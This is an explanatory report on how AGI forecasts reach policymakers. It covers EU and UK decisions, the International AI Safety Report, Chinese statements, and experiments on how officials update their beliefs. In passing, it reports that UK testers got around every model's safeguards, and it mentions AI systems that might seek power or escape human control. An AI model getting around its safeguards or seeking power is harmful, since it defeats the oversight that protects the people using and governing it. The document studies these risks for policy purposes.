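Von der Leyen also told lawmakers that Europe need not build the leading models to gain the most value from them. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and all of western Europe mastered. The comparison works if AI spreads gradually, as a tool that people learn to use. If models will soon design their successors, a country that only uses them could fall very far behind, or could share in a disaster it had no power to prevent. She made both points in one speech without reconciling them, though she did say Europe needed its own AI capabilities for national security.

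On 13 November the leaders of the EU's member states held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin. They heard from Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, and from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known forecasters of AI catastrophe, whose odds of extinction Sanders had quoted. Mensch joined the discussion of competitiveness and Hinton the discussion of AI's effects on society, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

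According to InfoCom, the preparatory note for the meeting covered dependence on foreign chips and cloud services, disinformation, privacy, cyberattacks and jobs. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* gives von der Leyen's figures: seven gigafactories, about €30 billion being raised for them, and at least €500 billion needed for "tech sovereignty". On the morning of the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, described the gigafactory plan as stalling. The Commission had linked these sites to AGI nineteen months earlier, and the leaders were still discussing how to pay for them. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said afterwards that Europe needed substantial extra funding to catch up, and tied it to the next long-term budget. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027.

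### Britain wrote its own scenarios

Britain went further than most governments in producing its own forecasts. In October 2023, a week before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for 2030. They differed on a few uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is and how well countries cooperate. The office gave the scenarios no probabilities and said they were not predictions.

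Officials can use scenarios like these to check a policy against several futures before adopting it. The last column below does this for a law that would bind only the few companies making the most powerful models.

| Scenario for 2030 | What happens | Would the law help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Capable, erratic open models cause accidents and misuse | Only if it applies before release |
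| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs with narrower systems, and the public turns against AI | Very little |
| AI "Wild West" | Many groups, some of them hostile states, run moderately capable systems | Very little |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general systems spread fast, and one company's claim to have AGI looks credible | A great deal |
| AI Disappoints | Progress slows and investors lose interest | It is hardly needed |

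The law would have the most effect in one of the five scenarios, which is an argument for combining it with other measures. But if officials thought the fourth scenario much more likely than the rest, it might still be the most valuable law they could pass. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so officials can't use them to judge whether it is. By late 2026 the fifth scenario looked the least likely, and parts of the first and fourth had happened.

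The scenarios came too late to have caused Britain's main decisions of 2023. The government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and the summit in June. It chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, an investor who had just written a newspaper essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". In a speech the same week the scenarios came out, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute. He said that people could lose control of AI in the most extreme and unlikely cases, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it.

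### A minister who expected AGI, and a bill that didn't come

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, repeated the promise in weaker terms. By late 2026 the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary for most of the first year, said in 2025 that he expected AI to be close to AGI, and to have reached it in some areas, by the end of the parliament, which must come by 2029. If he was right, a law that took two years to write and pass would have come into force shortly before the technology it was meant to regulate. Yet the bill slipped during his time in office. Ministers wanted American investment and good relations with the Trump administration, which opposed such regulation, and they were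 also in a long dispute with artists over AI and copyright. Kyle's case shows that officials can believe the forecasts and still hold back for other reasons.

The government's plans for computing power show a similar gap between what ministers expected and what they did. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by the investor Matt Clifford and accepted by ministers, called for public research computing to grow at least twentyfold by 2030, or to double about every 14 months. Training compute for the largest models was growing fourfold a year, which would multiply it about a thousand times over five years. The twentyfold target was generous for university researchers, but it did not follow from the trend at the frontier.

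Britain's most distinctive contribution is measuring what AI models can do. In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and it continued to test models before and after release. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, summarised two years of results. Models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about one time in ten in early 2024. The length of the hacking tasks they could do alone was doubling roughly every eight months. Testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this took longer on some newer models.

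The government measured these figures itself, which makes them more useful in a dispute with a company than a chief executive's prediction, though they don't include a date for AGI. Ministers almost certainly knew about them, since the institute belongs to the technology department and one of its leaders, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. Their effect on policy is harder to identify, because the government's most obvious instrument, the bill, hadn't appeared.

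Pressure in Parliament came mostly from campaigners. ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence, spent about a year meeting members one at a time. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 members of the Commons and Lords to back binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, compared the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear war. Members who signed accepted that superintelligence would threaten national security, without saying when. Their support is evidence that the idea had spread, but little evidence that *AI 2027* or any other dated forecast had reached them.

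### A report that governments commission but don't control

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain paid for it and chose Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

More than 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD have each nominated a member of an advisory panel. Independent researchers, about 100 of them for the latest edition, draft the chapters from published work. Panel members and outside reviewers comment on the drafts, and Bengio and the researchers then decide what to change, with help from a secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute.

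Governments don't approve Bengio's report line by line, as they do the summaries of the climate change reports that von der Leyen had in mind as a model. Line-by-line approval is slow and often weakens the summaries, but it makes the text hard for any government to disown later. Because governments that back Bengio's report haven't agreed to its wording, the writers are freer to describe dangers such as loss of control, but ministers can also ignore those warnings more easily. The report makes no policy recommendations, so officials can't cite it as advice to take a particular action.

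The arrangement has not kept everyone on board. The United States supported the 2025 edition, but reportedly declined to back the one in 2026.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues treat several paths to 2030 as plausible and do not predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. Progress could slow because of limits on data or energy, continue at about its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The edition draws on scenarios that the OECD developed at the same time, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the last of these, AI matches or exceeds people across most abilities by about 2030.

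This accurately reflects expert disagreement, but it is hard to budget with. A finance minister can accurately cite the report's first scenario to justify spending nothing, while a colleague can just as accurately cite the last to justify a crash programme.

The range also goes out of date quickly. In late 2025 the best models could complete software tasks of about half an hour with 80% success. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, they would have reached three hours around the middle of 2027. The early version of Mythos reached that length in May 2026, three months after the report came out. This makes the slower scenarios harder to defend, though one result on software tasks doesn't show that the "accelerates" scenario is right. Bengio's team had anticipated this problem and published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, between the yearly editions.

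The first full edition of the report appeared four months before von der Leyen's speech, and the EU had its own nominee on the panel. The report described expert opinion on the pace of progress as ranging from slow to extremely rapid. A Commission official asked for the basis of a claim about AI's future could have cited that range. According to L'Indipendente, the reply instead named Bengio and three chief executives. The report would have supported von der Leyen's point that nobody can plan seven years ahead, but not the date she gave.

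Governments have used the report mostly for advice and research planning. Experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, drew on it in 2025, as did researchers whom Singapore's government gathered that April to agree on priorities for safety research. No government appears to have named the report as its reason for a particular law or budget. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel, which is to report yearly and, like the existing report, avoid prescribing policy.

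### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese leaders have talked about general AI since 2023 without saying when they expect it to arrive. That April, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and guard against its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as chatbots. In the months after ChatGPT's release, local governments used the phrase for programmes to support large language models. An American who reads "AGI" in a translation may therefore think the author is describing a race to superhuman AI, when the author meant something like a national chatbot industry.

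Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, three weeks after *AI 2027* came out. He called for self-reliance in chips and software and for AI that serves practical uses. He described the risks as unprecedented and wanted early-warning and emergency-response systems. The official account of the session does not mention when AGI might arrive.

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people use AI. Use of AI devices and agents in key areas is meant to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence in 2027 would have little reason to set a target for device use three years later. This fits the AI Futures Project's August 2026 finding that China's leaders, unlike those in the scenario, hadn't merged the country's AI projects.

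Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, at least in public statements. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that mentions systems one day seeking power and competing with people for control. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that disorderly competition between countries over AI would be dangerous, and compared safety to having brakes before pressing the accelerator. None of these statements included a year in which the danger might arise.

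### What Chinese scholars have said

Researchers at state institutions have been more specific, but they give their own views, not the government's. Zhang Yaqin, director of an AI institute at Tsinghua University and a former president of the search company Baidu, has said that AGI is roughly 15 to 20 years away and that AI will master language and information well before the physical world and biology. His estimate is later than those of the American companies and close to the expert panel's.

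Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that people had not given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed the same meeting, which Britain chaired. China later nominated Zeng to the advisory panel for Bengio's report, so its government was at least willing to be represented by someone who held these views.

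The best Chinese evidence for the race that American commissioners feared also comes from a scholar. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, proposed that China pursue general AI as it had once pursued its nuclear bombs and first satellite. He made the proposal as a delegate to the national advisory assembly, which debates ideas but can't pass laws. The American commission called for a Manhattan Project 20 months later. But Zhu has long doubted that ever larger language models will lead to general intelligence, so trends in computing power would be a poor guide to what he wanted the state to build. No public plan has adopted his comparison since.

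Chinese technology news sites summarised *AI 2027*, and bloggers argued over its portrayal of China stealing American models. No senior official appears to have mentioned the scenario in public. That silence is weaker evidence of a lack of influence than it would be in Washington, because Chinese leaders rarely give long interviews and much of what they read reaches them in internal digests that outsiders never see. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether Chinese leaders have read a particular forecast.

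One way forecasts might have reached China's leaders is through meetings with AI developers. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, to a meeting with experts and business people, and Xi Jinping included him in another the following month. Liang had told an interviewer the previous year that AGI might be two, five or ten years away, and that it would come within his lifetime. He has said that building it is his company's purpose. The official accounts of the meetings don't record whether anyone asked him when he expected AGI to arrive.

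## Is there direct evidence that forecasts change officials' minds?

Nobody can know what Vance would have told Douthat about a pause if he had never read *AI 2027*. Researchers can get around this problem with an experiment in which they choose at random which officials receive some information. The officials who don't receive it show what would have happened without it. This settles two of the questions in the test for influence, whether an official was exposed and whether something else explains the change.

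Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether AI forecasts change officials' minds. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave officials research on other subjects or gave the public AI forecasts.

### Brazilian officials and a research finding

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run at conferences for Brazilian local governments. Brazil suits this kind of study because it has more than 5,000 mayors, each with considerable power over local policy.

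The first experiment measured the beliefs of 764 officials, nearly half of them mayors. Each estimated, privately on a tablet, how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered to sell them the result of a real trial, telling them only where it took place and how many children it covered. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could use them to pay. On average they offered 45, which the researchers valued very roughly at $36. Between 80% and 90% got the result free regardless of their offer, so the findings don't only describe officials who were keen to buy.

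Participants who saw a result then gave a new estimate that, on average, put about two-thirds of the weight on their old belief and one-third on the study. For example, an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (the usual unit for test scores) and learned that a trial had found 0.1 would move to about 0.3. But about 28% didn't move at all, 15% moved in the wrong direction and 13% moved further than the study justified. Some of this variation comes from rounding, because the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1.

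Most participants changed their estimates, and they showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed what they already thought. Some of the 28% may have wanted the research only to win arguments, paying for the result but keeping their old beliefs. These results are encouraging, but the researchers measured the change within minutes, and nobody had to defend it in public.

The second experiment tested whether showing research to officials changes policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payments, and gave attendees a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned mayors and tax staff to ask whether their municipalities used reminders.

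About 32% of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the likelihood of adoption by 10.3 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and they may have been unusually keen, so the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for those who didn't attend. The unscaled difference would have been about four points.

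The result is less certain than quotations of it suggest. With a standard error of 5.3 points, the data fit an effect of anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. The mayors may also have learned only that reminder letters were an option, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation might have worked as well as the evidence. But the evidence does seem to have changed beliefs about how well the letters worked, which were still about 20% closer to the presenter's figure more than a year later. This was true even among tax staff, so the information had spread inside the municipal government.

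### How people handle an uncertain result

The Brazilian officials saw one number from each trial. They paid attention to sample size, but much less than they should have. The Colombian trial had about 11 times as many children as the Jamaican one, but the researchers roughly estimated that officials treated it as only 1.8 times as informative.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examined uncertainty more closely by having participants spread probabilities over a range of possible effects of development programmes. This showed how sure they were as well as what they expected. The study surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only about a fifth were policymakers, meaning government programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were aid-agency staff and researchers.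 The policymakers were more optimistic about the programmes than the researchers were and surer of their estimates, although they knew less of the literature.

Vivalt and Coville then showed participants invented results for school programmes, some better and some worse than each person had predicted. Participants gave more weight to the results that were better than they had predicted. They also seemed to allow too little for wide confidence intervals, the ranges that show how imprecise an estimate is, but this effect was noisy and statistically significant in only one of the three main tests. In a simulation based on the results, a typical participant who saw six new studies would think a programme about 9% more effective than a perfectly rational learner would, and their range of likely effects would be 31% narrower.

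Neglecting uncertainty would matter more for AI forecasts, which have very wide ranges. Suppose an official expects AGI around 2060, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and then hears a forecast of 2030. A rational official would give the new forecast a weight equal to the variance of their own estimate (the standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of that variance and the forecast's variance. This is a simplification because real timelines are skewed.

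| Standard deviation of the new forecast | Weight it deserves | Official's new date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 / (100 + 100) = 50% | 2045 |
| 20 years | 100 / (100 + 400) = 20% | 2054 |
| 30 years | 100 / (100 + 900) = 10% | 2057 |

An official who treats every forecast like one in the top row will move their estimate to 2045 each time, so a vague forecast with a memorable year would change their mind as much as a precise one.

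Participants were more careful with money. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Similarly, Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to study the path to AGI.

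Vivalt and Coville also found that people judged precision better from sample sizes than from confidence intervals. But reporting sample sizes could make expert surveys seem more accurate than they are. Testing more children makes a trial more precise, but the 1,580 researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey had mostly seen the same evidence, so polling more researchers wouldn't make their guess about 2042 much more accurate.

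### AI timelines shown to the public

The best experiment on the dates in AI forecasts tested members of the public rather than officials. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read about "transformative AI" causing job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When the researchers combined the three groups, reading any forecast did raise concern about unemployment, but it didn't change which policies people wanted.

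UC Merced's news article, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, gives a slightly different account of the result, reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. Both accounts report that policy preferences hardly changed. The study could have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a gap of up to five or six percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance.

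This is some evidence against the idea that an early date creates urgency. Reading that AI will take jobs seems to have a small effect, and whether the date given is 2026 or 2060 seems to make almost no difference. But Menon and Zhang tested dates for job losses, not for loss of control or a race with China, where the case for acting depends more on the date. Their participants were also members of the public, who, unlike officials, don't have to decide things like whether to approve a power station this year.

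Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports an experiment in which researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants remained more worried about present harms such as job losses, bias and disinformation. Legislators have similar interests, judging by the House Democrats' listening session in July 2026, where jobs, energy and child safety dominated.

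The evidence is thinner still for narrative scenarios like those in a war game. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being president during a crisis set off by a Chinese AI breakthrough. They gave higher estimates on average, the opposite of what people fear from such stories. But with about 21 people in each group and answers that typically differ by 25 points from person to person, chance alone could produce a 15-point gap between the group averages. The participants also weren't officials. No one appears to have published before-and-after measurements of officials' beliefs from an AI war game.

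It is unclear how far results from the public apply to officials. Vivalt and Coville also ran their survey on paid online workers and found no significant difference between the workers' biases and those of policymakers. But they surveyed only about 85 policymakers, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Surveys repeated over time

A cheaper approach is to ask the same questions every year and see whether answers change after a big forecast. But answers were changing anyway. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), based on a repeated, nationally representative survey of American adults, found that people saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021. It also found that they expected sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings, to arrive increasingly soon.

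Researchers surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became famous. Support for regulating AI grew, and among Republican officials it rose towards a majority. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. ChatGPT, the news coverage and scientists' warnings all reached them within a few months, so the surveys can't show which of these affected their views.

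A similar survey taken before and after *AI 2027* would have had the same weakness. If it had found congressional staff more worried in December 2025 than in March 2025, researchers would have needed to compare them with staff who had not heard of the scenario during those nine months to tell whether it caused the change.

### Why tax letters are an easy case

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap and simple, and several randomised trials had measured their effect. Mayors had already said they wanted more tax revenue. A mayor convinced by the presenter knew exactly what to do next and could order it without anyone's permission, and no obvious group would oppose it.

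An AI forecast has almost none of these advantages. Nobody can run a trial of whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and serious forecasters disagree about the date by decades. Even an official who accepts a date must still choose what to do about it, and among people who agreed on the date, some have recommended a crash programme and others a slowdown. A member of Congress also needs a majority to pass a bill, which AI companies and the White House may oppose. Officials often hear AI dates from companies that want something from them, whereas the Brazilian mayors heard about the letters from an organisation that worked for them.

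The beliefs experiment is probably more relevant to forecasts than the policy one, because officials only had to change an estimate. But they were learning the result of a completed trial, while a forecast gives them another person's estimate.

The comparison may also understate what forecasts do. Hjort and colleagues note that their experiment could not capture less direct effects, such as gradually changing how people think or informing citizens. An experiment that checked on mayors after two years would miss effects that took longer to appear.

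### A study that could settle more of it

A version of the Brazilian experiment is feasible with American state legislators and their staff. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, many states are writing AI laws, and bipartisan organisations already hold conferences for them.

The organisers would randomly assign people who had agreed to attend an AI briefing to one of three versions of it. Every version would cover the same current systems and include the same list of easy actions, such as asking a state agency whether it has a plan for a large AI-assisted cyberattack. The first group would get nothing more, the second would also see expert forecasts of AGI with the full range of dates, and the third would read a short scenario built around the median of those forecasts. Because every group would get the list, any difference between them would come from the forecast and not the recommendation.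 Hjort and colleagues could not separate these two effects.

The study needs far fewer people if it assigns them to groups after they have agreed to come. Suppose about a third of the comparison group takes one of the listed actions and a forecast adds ten points, as in Brazil. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 360 people in each group. If the researchers instead assigned people to receive invitations and 38% accepted, the difference would shrink to about four points and each group would need roughly 2,400 people. Three groups of 360, plus a quarter more to cover dropouts, comes to 1,350 people.

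Each participant would use Vivalt and Coville's method to spread 100 points across possible dates for AGI, including "never". They would do this before the briefing, straight after it and a year later, which would show whether a scenario makes people expect AGI sooner and whether it makes them more certain about the timing. Participants would also divide an imaginary budget and say whether the state should require safety tests, build more power stations or do nothing yet.

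Participants' public statements and actions would matter more than their answers. People who didn't know which group each participant was in would read bills, hearing transcripts and speeches from the year before and the year after, and record new positions separately from new vocabulary. If readers of the scenario quoted it in speeches but sponsored the same bills as everyone else, they would have used it symbolically. If they began asking agencies about loss of control and the other groups didn't, the scenario would have changed how they saw the problem. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would not invalidate the comparison, because all three groups would hear about it.

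The researchers would have to assign whole offices rather than individuals, since a legislator and an aide will talk to each other. Conversations between offices would still make the forecasts' effect look smaller than it is. The same design would suit war games, one of the ways forecasts reached Congress. If organisers had more volunteers than places, they could draw lots to choose who plays in the first session, survey all the volunteers before and after it, and let the rest play later.
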